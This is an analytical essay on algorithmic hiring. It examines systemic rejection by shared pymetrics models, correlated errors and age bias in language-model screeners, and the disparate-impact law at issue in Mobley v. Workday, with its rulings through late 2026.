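*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many employers rely on the same algorithm or on similar ones. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if every field has the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can hurt employers even when nothing unusual happens. In its model, two firms each hire one person, ranking the candidates either with their own recruiters or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than the recruiters. In some cases each firm does better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet the two would hire better people overall if both relied on recruiters. This is because, when both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the next person on the same list after the first has hired the top candidate, so errors in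 that list can affect both hires. The second firm's own recruiters would have assessed the remaining candidates independently.

Kleinberg and Raghavan also mention a separate worry, that applicants rated poorly by the shared algorithm could be locked out of the market. Creel and Hellman (2022) built a moral argument on this in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*. In their view, an arbitrary decision is not usually a moral concern in itself. It becomes one when many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, because a person can then lose access to a broad range of opportunities for no good reason.

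Creel, Jurafsky and Liang also worked with Bommasani on *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), which tested the idea on public datasets. Models that shared training data produced bad outcomes for the same people more often, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) reported a similar pattern in commercial use, and better models did little to reduce it. Creel told Smith that the pymetrics study was the first to show the effect in real hiring data.

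### Why one vendor's models agree

Two employers will agree most simply if they use the same model, because it gives an applicant the same score both times. At pymetrics, 42 models served more than one employer, and 142 pairs of employers shared at least one model. But very few people applied to two employers with the same model, so shared models explain little of the systemic rejection in the data.

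Most of it must come from different models scoring people similarly. Since pymetrics reused game results for 330 days and most games were the same for every job, the models largely worked from the same measurements. If two models gave higher scores for risk-taking, someone who played the balloon game cautiously would lose points with both. The models also shared some training data, because pymetrics drew the negative examples for all of them from its own database.

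Reusing the results also repeats any errors in them. If someone played badly because of a headache or a slow computer, that result would count in their applications to every pymetrics client for almost a year. In the interview with Smith, Bana advises job seekers to apply widely, because more applications "through identical pipelines won't generate new evaluations."

The study counts positions, not employers, so some people may have been assessed by the same model several times at a single company. This was probably uncommon, because applicants in a random sample were assessed by an average of 1.23 different models, close to the average of 1.24 applications per person in the full data.

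### How many rejections chance would produce

Some people will fail everywhere even if the models' decisions have nothing to do with one another. Bommasani and colleagues estimate how many from the selection rate at each position. For $N$ people who each apply for the same number of positions, the *baseline of independence* is

$$\text{baseline} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\prod_{j \in A_i}(1-s_j)$$

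where $A_i$ is the set of positions that person $i$ applied for and $s_j$ is the selection rate at position $j$. For each set of positions, the formula gives the chance of a full set of rejections if a different, randomly chosen applicant had applied for each one.

Across the whole dataset, the models turned down 41.8% of applications. If every position had that rate, about 3% of people with four applications would fail them all, since $0.418^4 \approx 0.03$. The table compares this simplified baseline with the actual results:

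| Applications per person | People | Expected to fail everywhere | Actually failed everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35,712 | 3% (about 1,090 people) | 10% (about 3,570 people) |
| 10 | 522 | 0.02% (fewer than one person) | 4% (about 21 people) |

The researchers' own baseline, which uses each position's actual rate, was also below the observed rate for every number of applications.

These groups are small. About 84% of applicants applied only once, so their results can't show whether models agree, and only about 1% applied exactly four times. Only 522 people applied ten times, so the true rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 6%. The data also cover only pymetrics positions, and someone rejected for four of those may have applied for 40 other jobs. Stanford HAI therefore goes too far in claiming that the tools "shut the same people out of jobs everywhere they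 apply."

Another possible problem is that people who find a job stop applying, so those who apply a fourth time will include more people with early rejections. This effect is probably small, because positions drew so many applications, and the models recommended so many of them, that most recommendations can't have led to a job. Even if one in five had, only about 4% of people with four applications would have received no recommendation if the decisions were independent.

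A more likely explanation is that some people did consistently much worse than others. In a hypothetical example where 15% of applicants are rejected 87% of the time and the rest 34% of the time, the overall rejection rate is still 42%. But 9.7% of people applying to four positions would be rejected from all four, and 3.7% of people applying to ten would be rejected from all ten, close to the actual figures. Other mixtures would also fit, and none would explain why some applicants scored low.

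### Simulating hundreds of applications

An applicant who was rejected four times might have succeeded on a fifth application. At the researchers' request, pymetrics scored a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models, as if each person had applied for every job. Of the 939 people in the results, the least successful was recommended by 52 models, or 11%, so nobody was rejected by every model.

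People don't apply for every job, so the researchers also tested a more realistic range. For each person, they took the models that had actually assessed that person and added every model that shared an applicant with one of those. This gave an average of 145 models per person, from which they drew at random. They had to draw 25 models before fewer than 0.1% of people were rejected by all of them. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

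It would take 25 applications to leave almost nobody without a recommendation, but most people would get one within the first few. Because 0.1% of 939 is less than one person, the figure of 25 depends on a handful of the lowest scorers. Only 19 of the 3.4 million applicants applied for 20 or more pymetrics positions. A recommendation only puts someone in front of a recruiter, so getting an interview could take more applications.

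The simulation also suggests that the simplified baseline of 3% is too low. At a rejection rate of 41.8%, eight independent applications would be enough to bring the share of people rejected everywhere below 0.1%. It took 10 in the simulation, which implies a rejection rate of roughly 46 to 50%. If people with four applications faced similar odds, about 5 or 6% of them would be rejected everywhere by chance. The actual 10% would then be about twice the expected rate instead of three times.

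### The comparison with 108 large companies

Bommasani and colleagues looked for the same pattern in hiring that didn't depend on a single vendor. They used employers' replies to the fictitious applications in Kline, Rose and Walters's *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), an experiment on discrimination at 108 companies. The baseline, which assumes that applicants' outcomes at different employers are independent, fits these replies well. It predicts that 33.3% of fictitious applicants with four applications would hear from no employer, and 28.9% heard from none. Across all numbers of applications, the differences are no larger than chance would explain ($p = 0.69$). Bommasani and colleagues conclude that, as far as they know, the excess of systemic rejection is distinctive to algorithmic hiring. Stanford HAI takes the contrast as a sign that "market concentration matters."

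The comparison is too weak to support either conclusion. Kline and colleagues assigned names and other traits to their résumés at random, and designed the rest so that each employer would find the résumés equally appealing. None of the fictitious applicants was much stronger than the others, so employers had little reason to favor or reject the same ones. The baseline would probably have fit almost as well if all 108 companies had bought their software from the same vendor.

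Even widespread discrimination would barely have shown up in this test. Kline and colleagues found that distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. If every employer had penalized those names by this amount, and applicants had heard nothing 75% of the time on average, the share of applicants with four failures would have risen from 31.64% to 31.68%.

The researchers also had to decide which résumés to count as the same applicant, since Kline and colleagues rarely sent an identical résumé to two jobs. They matched résumés by name, race, gender, age group and a few details such as club memberships, and ignored other differences. If those differences affected employers' replies, the replies would look more independent of each other than they would for a real person using one résumé.

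A fairer comparison would follow real applicants through several unrelated vendors, or through employers that rely on recruiters. Recruiters may also reject the same people repeatedly without any software, for example if most of them dislike long gaps in employment.

### Whether the rejections were mistakes

Real applicants differ in ways that a good test should detect. Someone who can't type will fail an accurate typing test at every employer that uses one, so it would be a sign of bad tests if each employer's decisions were independent of the others'. If pymetrics's games measured abilities that most of its clients needed, some systemic rejection would be a sign that the games worked.

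Bommasani and colleagues had no outside data on applicants' quality, so they can't tell whether the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well. They concede that this affects their finding about those applicants, though it doesn't weaken the finding of adverse impact.

The excess over the baseline could therefore have at least three sources: real differences in ability, lasting traits that the games measure but the jobs don't require, and one-off errors that pymetrics reused for 330 days. Only the first would justify the rejections. The published rates combine all three, but data on people who applied again after the 330 days, and so replayed the games, could help isolate the one-off errors. If their old and new results agreed much less than two results from the same round of play, reused errors would be a large part of the problem.

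### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models raise the same issue on a larger scale, because employers that buy from different vendors may still end up with similar models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

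Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate labor markets. In each market, up to 20 firms advertised the same job, and each interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen at random, 0.3% of applicants would have gotten no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. The researchers note that some of these applicants may have been a poor fit for the job. The pymetrics study has the same difficulty.

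Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much depends on the choice of baseline. They reanalyzed the question data with a model from educational testing:

$$\Pr(Y_{ij}=1) = \sigma(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

Here $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if language model $j$ gets item $i$ right, $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the item is, and $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. Two models may agree only because both fail on hard questions. When Jo and colleagues accounted for differences in item difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some became slightly negative.

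In hiring, a weak applicant corresponds to a hard question. The baseline in the pymetrics study accounts for how selective each position is but treats all applicants as equally strong. Adding a measure of each applicant's strength would probably shrink the excess.

But the source of that measure of applicants' strength would matter. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, their method attributed the models' agreement to hard questions and found almost no excess agreement. The excess appeared once they added other companies' models for comparison. Similarly, if researchers estimated applicants' strength from pymetrics's scores alone, a good applicant whom all the models scored too low would look weak. The researchers would need results from other tests, or from people's work after hiring.

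An experiment can avoid this problem by holding the applicant's qualifications fixed. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten language models choose between pairs of invented candidates in 76 occupations. They changed only the name and graduation date of one candidate in each pair, to suggest a different race, gender or age. They counted that candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other candidate more than half the time.

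The base versions of the models, which had learned only to predict text, excluded 5.6% of candidates. The finished versions, which had further training to follow instructions and give useful answers, excluded 17.3%. If the models chose independently, they would exclude about 1%. But one candidate in each pair has to lose, so ten models that always agreed on the better one would exclude about half. A higher rate can therefore come from better judgment, and Bone and colleagues think this explains most of the increase, since the finished models gave more weight to skills and degrees.

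In the finished models, exclusion ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across the eight combinations of race, gender and age. Age mattered most, with 20.1% of older candidates excluded and 14.5% of younger ones. Better judgment can't explain these differences, because the groups had the same qualifications. The finished models were better at assessing skills, but they also shared a bias against older applicants.

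### Whether fewer people find work

Systemic rejection doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people get jobs. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if the numbers of jobs and applicants are fixed, the same number of people go without work whether or not employers share an algorithm. Sharing one changes which people those are. When every firm uses the same ranking, the first hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up, whom the first turned down.

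Creel argues that only applicants whom the software passes on to a human recruiter have had a chance at the job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the others had a chance too, before the software screened them out, and that reaching the recruiter is usually worth little to someone who doesn't get the job. The pymetrics data end at the software's recommendation, so they can't show whether systemic rejection kept anyone from getting a job.

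A shared algorithm may even benefit applicants on average. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a theoretical result in which monoculture leaves employers worse off and applicants better off. Applicants whom the algorithm ranks highly get several offers and can choose among them. Likewise, in Kim and colleagues' simulated market, applicants who got jobs liked those jobs best when every firm used the same language model. These gains go to applicants who were already doing well. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) adds that inequality between groups may grow if employers' rankings agree more closely about one group than about another.

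It also matters whether the same people are rejected everywhere every year. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that they would be, because any decent algorithm would respond to recent job performance, new credentials and other things that change. In their view, a shared algorithm that ranks people only on traits they can't change is a caricature. pymetrics was closer to that caricature than their argument suggests. Its models used only data on how people played the games, so a new degree or a year of good work would not have counted, and applicants could not play again for 330 days.

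## Mobley v. Workday and what a failed test means in court

No US employment law bars multiple employers from rejecting the same person. But a rejected applicant can sue if the hiring software disadvantages a protected group, such as Black applicants or people over 40. *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in federal court in California in 2023, tests whether applicants can bring that claim against the company that sells the software. The court has not yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Even a clear failure of the four-fifths rule wouldn't settle that question, because it is evidence for only the first of three steps in a disparate-impact case.

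### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, a North Carolina company, required a diploma and passing scores on two general aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones. White employees without diplomas were already doing the same work well. The Court ruled against the company because it had not shown that the requirements were related to the jobs. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

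In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), an early ruling in *Mobley*, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that a plaintiff must first show a significant disparity for a protected group, a specific practice, and a causal link between the two. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is, in Title VII's words, "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity." If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with less effect on the group and that the employer refuses to adopt.

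The Stanford-led findings apply to the first step. At 82 positions, pymetrics's models recommended Black applicants at a much lower rate than the most-selected group, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A plaintiff could easily name the practice without saying which game was responsible, because Title VII lets her challenge a process as a whole if its parts can't be separated. The models produced the recommendations, so they caused the gap. But she would still have to connect that gap to actual rejections, and the study has no data on what employers did with the recommendations.

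She would also face two practical problems. The paper names no employers, and an applicant usually has to file a charge with the EEOC within 180 or 300 days. The last application in the data is from December 2022, so almost all claims over these decisions have probably expired.

The second step depends on whether the games predict performance in each job, which Bommasani and colleagues did not measure. The third step requires a comparison with other ways of choosing employees. pymetrics tried many candidate models before it released one, so a plaintiff could ask whether a discarded model would have chosen equally good employees with a smaller gap, but nobody outside the company can answer that. The lack of evidence hurts the employer at the second step, where it has to prove that its test is job-related, and hurts the plaintiff at the third, where the plaintiff has to prove that a better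 alternative exists.

An employer that passes the four-fifths rule can still lose at the first step, because courts aren't bound by the rule. Many ask instead whether chance could explain the gap. The pooled ratio of 0.90 at pymetrics passes the rule but would not by itself end a lawsuit. The pooled gap between white and Black applicants was 5.8 percentage points. With about 155,000 applications from Black applicants and at least 480,000 from white applicants, that gap is roughly 40 standard errors wide, and courts have treated two or three as suspicious. A judge might still consider the gap too small to matter in practice, or refuse to combine data from 156 employers.

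### Connecticut v. Teal and the biased stage

An employer with a biased screening step might point out that the people it finally hired were a balanced group. The Supreme Court rejected this defense in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Four Black employees of a state agency had worked as supervisors on a provisional basis for almost two years. To keep the job, they had to pass a written exam, and they failed it. These were the results for everyone who took it:

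| Stage | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 26 of 48 (54%) | 206 of 259 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted in the end | 11 of 48 (23%) | 35 of 259 (14%) | 1.70 |

The exam would have failed the test used in the Stanford-led study, with a $z$ of about 3.8. About a month before the trial, the state promoted some of the candidates who had passed, and then argued that Black candidates had done better overall.

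The Court ruled for the four employees by five votes to four. Justice William Brennan wrote that Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete, so promoting other Black candidates did not make up for excluding these four with a test that might be irrelevant to the job. Justice Lewis Powell argued in dissent that because the plaintiffs had used figures for the whole group to show harm, the state should be able to use them in its defense.

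A pymetrics client would therefore need more than balanced hiring figures to defend a failing position. The "bottom line" policy in the Uniform Guidelines wouldn't help much, because it concerns when federal agencies choose to act and doesn't limit private lawsuits. Pooling results across jobs is an even weaker defense. The state in *Teal* had at least balanced its promotions within one job, while a vendor's pooled ratio combines applicants for different jobs, often at different companies.

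Nobody who failed the exam in *Teal* could be promoted. The comparison therefore fits pymetrics only at employers that rejected everyone the software did not recommend.

### The claims against Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression and a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and received no offers. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. In February 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination by race, age and disability, and named no employer as a defendant.

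Lin dismissed the first version of his complaint in January 2024 but let him revise it. According to the employment-law blog Law and the Workplace (2024), she found that one man's experience was not enough to show a broad disparity and that it was unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools" he was challenging. In July 2024 she let the revised disparate-impact claims continue but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool disadvantages a group is not the same as intending that result.

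At this stage, a plaintiff only has to make a plausible case. Lin inferred a possible disparity from the number of rejections, and compared Mobley's record to that of 100 qualified applicants like him who were all rejected by one employer. The comparison favors Mobley because any weakness in his résumé could count against him every time, while 100 applicants would have different résumés. Long runs of rejection also happen by chance when jobs are hard to get. If each application had a 2% chance of success, someone who applied 100 times would have about a 13% chance of being rejected every time.

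Mobley's complaint connects to the Stanford-led study through its allegation that Workday's screening tools incorporate "pymetrics" that use neuroscience data and AI. It also alleges that the algorithms learn only from a company's current employees. Workday told the court, without offering evidence at the time, that the feature in question, its Assessment Connector, only gives employers access to other companies' AI. The dispute has since moved to other features that compare résumés with job postings or search past applicants, so the study's failure rates can't show whether those features discriminate.

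### When a vendor is the employer's agent

Title VII defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination do the same. Lin held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated to it a traditional part of their role, such as rejecting applicants. She contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley alleges that Workday's software recommends some candidates and rejects others.

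Workday relied on a 1993 decision in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to hold individual supervisors liable. Lin replied that the appeals court had wanted to protect individuals with limited resources, and that Workday wasn't one. At the hearing, she had asked about a hypothetical vendor selling a tool designed to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges without the employer's knowledge. Workday's lawyer accepted that such an employer would not be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that nobody would be liable in that case unless vendors could be liable as agents.

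She rejected Mobley's other theory, that Workday is an employment agency, because it doesn't find candidates for employers.

The agent theory may be open to attack on appeal. In traditional agency law, an agent acts under the control of whoever hired it. Yet one of Lin's reasons for setting aside the 1993 decision was that Mobley had not described Workday's tools as tightly controlled by its customers. In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) argues that a right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. An employer can't see how the algorithm works, but it can turn off a feature, overrule a result or cancel the contract. A client has similar control over a professional whose judgment it doesn't direct. This argument is persuasive for software that employers can switch off, but no appeals court has ruled on it in this case.

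Chang also argues that the theory survives *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to federal agencies' readings of unclear laws. Lin's ruling supports him because she based the agent theory on the wording of the statutes and on earlier cases rather than on the EEOC's guidance.

### The age-discrimination collective

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go forward as a *collective action*, a lawsuit that people join by opting in. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020. Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened them without recommending them, and the employer must have received that result unless Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

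The ruling was preliminary and mainly allowed Mobley to notify other applicants. Workday had warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period. Chang writes that the collective includes about that many, but Lin called the figure a rough estimate that ignored the limits she had set. By November 2026, a little over 15,000 people had joined.

Workday objected that its tools could affect applicants differently at different employers. Lin answered that most large disparate-impact cases include some regions or divisions with no discriminatory effect. If one policy applies to everyone, plaintiffs can use statistics to prove its net effect. She accepted for now that Workday's recommendation system was such a policy.

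This reasoning is in tension with the Stanford-led study, in which Bommasani and colleagues separate the positions because pooling can hide bias. Plaintiffs who sue a vendor on behalf of applicants to many employers have a reason to pool, because it helps them show that all the applicants faced one policy. If applicants had sued pymetrics together, the company could have replied that about nine in ten of the positions tested passed for Black applicants, and that each client had its own model or shared one with only a few others. The position-level findings would be more useful to an applicant suing over a single job.

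The law on age discrimination also differs from Title VII. An employer can defend a practice by proving that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity, and the plaintiff gets no third step. Appeals courts in two other parts of the country have ruled that job applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims under this law. Workday made the same argument and added that *Loper Bright* had undermined the earlier decision on which Lin relied. She rejected both arguments in March 2026, according to HR Dive. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the question to the Ninth Circuit immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday could still win on this point on appeal after a final judgment.

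### The California claims

Mobley asked in November 2025 to add three plaintiffs, claims of sex discrimination, and claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Lin at first dismissed the California claims because the plaintiffs had not connected the alleged discrimination to the state. The plaintiffs then alleged that Workday designs and runs its screening tools at its California headquarters.

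Lin let those claims proceed on June 22, 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday wanted its liability to depend on whether its customers were liable. Lin relied instead on a 2023 decision by California's highest court, under which an agent is "directly liable" for its own actions on an employer's behalf. She also decided that applicants in other states can use California law to challenge conduct that took place in California. A vendor based there could therefore face claims under California law from applicants across the country.

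In the same ruling, Lin removed a claim that Workday's tools disadvantage Asian American applicants, on the procedural ground that the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it. As a result, the court may never examine the kind of disparity that the Stanford-led study found at 47 positions.

### Where the case stands in December 2026

The plaintiffs have asked Lin to certify nationwide class actions over race, sex, age and disability. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed certification and asked her to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes both filings. Lin will hear the arguments on March 9, 2027.

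Workday maintains that recruiters at each employer make the decisions, so a court could judge Workday's role only one job at a time. Two companies built the three features now in dispute, and each customer chooses whether to turn them on. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of the people who joined the collective.

One of Workday's figures weakens the inference Lin drew from Mobley's many rejections. In their declarations, the plaintiffs describe applying to 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. Workday points out that they report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both sets of employers. If this is correct, the features can't explain most of the rejections. But most applications fail with or without the features, and the features could still lower one group's success rate at the 112 employers.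 Someone would have to compare success rates by group to find out.

That comparison may be hard to make. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data Workday handed over doesn't include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. In 2025 Lin suggested that graduation years could stand in for age. The plaintiffs also asked for the results of Workday's own bias tests. A magistrate judge denied the request in May 2026 because Workday's lawyers had compiled the test data, which made it confidential between lawyer and client (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). A vendor that has its lawyers run its bias tests may therefore be able to keep bad results out of court.

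### Whether the risk lies with the employer

Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the Stanford-led study, told HCAMag that "the legal exposure sits with the hiring firm, not the vendor," but added that it probably depends on the vendor. She is right about the hiring firm, because Lin wrote that employers can't escape liability by handing their hiring to a third party. Nothing in Lin's rulings protects Workday's customers from separate lawsuits.

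The rulings contradict the second half of the statement. A vendor can itself count as an employer under the 2024 decision, and can be directly liable in California under the 2026 decision. Neither decision establishes that Workday broke the law, but Workday clearly has some legal exposure, since it has spent more than three years defending the lawsuit.

A vendor's risk probably depends on how much of the decision its software makes. A program that applies an employer's own rule resembles Lin's spreadsheet. pymetrics did much more, since its own models scored the applicants. Under Lin's reasoning, it would have struggled to argue that it only supplied a tool.

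Bana gave two reasons for her view, both about regulators rather than lawsuits by applicants. The first was that New York City's audit law puts the main duties on employers, which is correct. The second was that the EEOC's current enforcement plan makes AI screening a priority. She may have been thinking of the plan the agency adopted in 2023, since the current one moves away from disparate impact.

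### Federal enforcement since 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on April 23, 2025. In it, he declared a policy to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" and told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, including under Title VII. But a president can't repeal a statute, and the order doesn't bind courts or private plaintiffs.

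The EEOC supported Mobley earlier in the case and cited its own guidance on hiring algorithms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The agency removed that guidance from its website in January 2025. In September 2025, the Associated Press reported on an internal memo in which the EEOC told its staff to close pending disparate-impact charges by the end of the month. People whose charges it closes can still sue on their own, but they lose an investigator who could demand an employer's records.

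The change ended few AI cases because there were hardly any. Even before the order, the EEOC had never started its own lawsuit over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The agency did sue the tutoring company iTutorGroup in 2022 over software that automatically rejected older applicants, but that software applied a fixed age limit. The agency still pursues cases like that, which involve intentional discrimination.

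The Uniform Guidelines remain in effect while the White House reviews the EEOC's proposal to withdraw its portions of them. Withdrawal would remove the most familiar source of the four-fifths rule and of the instruction to keep records for each job. The argument for examining each job separately would still hold, because Title VII itself requires an employer to justify a practice "for the position in question."

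### Whether unequal results are discrimination

Critics of disparate impact argue that unequal results are not discrimination if the employer treated everyone the same. Groups of applicants may differ in education, experience or skill for reasons the employer did not cause, and an accurate test will then pass them at different rates. Critics also argue that the doctrine encourages employers to equalize results, because proving that a test is job-related is expensive and may not convince a judge, while an employer that selects groups at equal rates will probably never have to try. Powell predicted in his *Teal* dissent that public employers with little money might adopt simple hiring quotas. Executive Order 14281 similarly says that the doctrine all but requires employers to balance their workforces by race.

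In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because few minority candidates had scored high enough and it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the white and Hispanic firefighters who had done well. Justice Antonin Scalia added that the Court would eventually have to decide whether disparate-impact law is compatible with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

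Defenders of the doctrine point to cases like *Griggs*, where a requirement kept out Black workers and didn't help the company identify who could do the job. A requirement that does predict performance can be upheld at the second step, however unequal its results. Title VII also doesn't require employers to give any group preference to correct an imbalance, and since 1991 it has banned adjusting test scores by race. Defenders add that some employers discriminate on purpose and hide it well, so a rule that required proof of intent would miss them.

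The two sides would probably disagree about pymetrics's use of data on race to decide which measurements a model could keep. A critic could call this aiming for a racial ratio. A defender could reply that if a measurement lowers one group's scores and adds little to the prediction, dropping it removes an unnecessary barrier. *Ricci* supports the defender's legal position, because the majority accepted that employers may consider the effect on racial groups while designing a test, before anyone takes it.

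The Stanford-led study can't show which side is right. If the games don't predict performance, the critics' point about real differences is much weaker, since the employer gains nothing by selecting for a difference irrelevant to the job. If they do, the employer should be able to prove it. The remaining disagreement is about who should lose when nobody knows whether the games predict performance. Title VII assigns that risk to the employer, which chose the test and keeps the performance records. This seems fair for a company that screens thousands of people for one job, but it is harder on a small firm with too few employees to validate any test.

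## Tests of language models that screen résumés

The pymetrics data end in 2022 and come from games, but many newer hiring tools use language models to read résumés. Researchers have tested these models mostly by changing the name on a résumé and checking whether the result changes. In models released since 2024, the differences are usually small, and they favor Black and female candidates more often than white and male ones. But this kind of test can't detect the problem found at pymetrics, whose models were never given applicants' names. Detecting it requires data on real applicants. The main study of recent language models with such data comes from a vendor that compared them with its own product.

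### How a name-swap test works

The method comes from experiments with fictitious applications, such as the one by Kline, Rose and Walters. With software, a researcher can submit the same résumé twice, once under a name common among white Americans and once under one common among Black Americans. The model gives each version a score, a yes or no, or a place in a ranking. Only the name differs, so any consistent gap between the results must come from it.

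For yes-or-no answers, only the pairs with two different answers matter. Suppose the model accepts only the white-named version in $b$ pairs and only the Black-named version in $c$ pairs, out of $N$ pairs in total. Then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{N}, \qquad \chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

and the gap is statistically significant if $\chi^2$ is above 3.84. When Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, $b$ was 953, $c$ was 443 and $N$ was 24,024. The gap was 2.12 percentage points in favor of white names, and $\chi^2$ was about 186.

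### The University of Washington test

Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan ran the best-known early test for *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). They used three embedding models, which turn a document into a long list of numbers so that documents with similar meanings get similar lists. A search tool can then score a résumé $\mathbf{r}$ by how closely its list points in the same direction as the list for the job description $\mathbf{j}$:

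$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{j}}{\|\mathbf{r}\|\,\|\mathbf{j}\|}$$

Wilson and Caliskan used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, from chief executive to schoolteacher. They gave the résumés 80 first names, 20 each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The surname was always Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans. For each job, they selected the highest-scoring 10% of résumés and tested whether one group appeared significantly more often.

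The models favored white names in 85.1% of the tests for race and Black names in 8.6%. In the 27 tests for gender, they favored men 14 times and women three times. Black men did worst, and the models never favored them over white men. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) write in their Brookings Institution summary, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, that Black men's names were "selected" 0% of the time against white men's. The 0% is the share of these tests that favored Black men, and the models still selected many résumés with their names.

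The white names were also chosen to be about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, to reflect the US population. Part of the preference may therefore have been for more common names, though the effect on a Black applicant would be the same.

In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the data for one of the models, GritLM, to measure how large the gaps were, which counting tests doesn't show. They compared white men with Black men, selected the top 50 résumés in each simulated screening, and divided the lower selection rate by the higher. The ratio averaged 0.763 and was below 0.8 in 55% of the screenings.

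Those figures are less serious than they sound, because chance alone can produce low ratios. If the model had picked 50 résumés at random from two large groups of equal size, the ratio would have averaged about 0.81 and fallen below 0.8 in 48% of screenings. The average expected from chance is probably even lower, because copies of one résumé under different names get similar scores and tend to be selected together. Chance is a much weaker explanation for the extreme cases. The lowest ratio was 0.042, when the model picked 48 résumés from one group and two from the other. As at pymetrics, the average was near 0.8 but individual results varied very widely.

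A recruiter who reviews the software's recommendations might not correct them. Kyra Wilson and colleagues later ran an experiment in which 528 people chose among candidates with the help of AI recommendations. Participants followed biased recommendations unless the bias was obvious, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

### Smaller gaps in newer models

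Gao and colleagues tested 14 chat models, which answer in words, on 6,006 real entry-level job postings. They wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each posting and asked the models whether to invite the candidate to a phone screen. These are some of the results, in percentage points:

| Model | Released | Gap by race | Gap by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 for white names | 1.92 for men |
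| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 0.35 for Black names (not significant) | 5.80 for women |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 for Black names | 0.84 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 0.14 for Black names (not significant) | 0.11 for men (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 1.60 for Black names | 0.67 for women |

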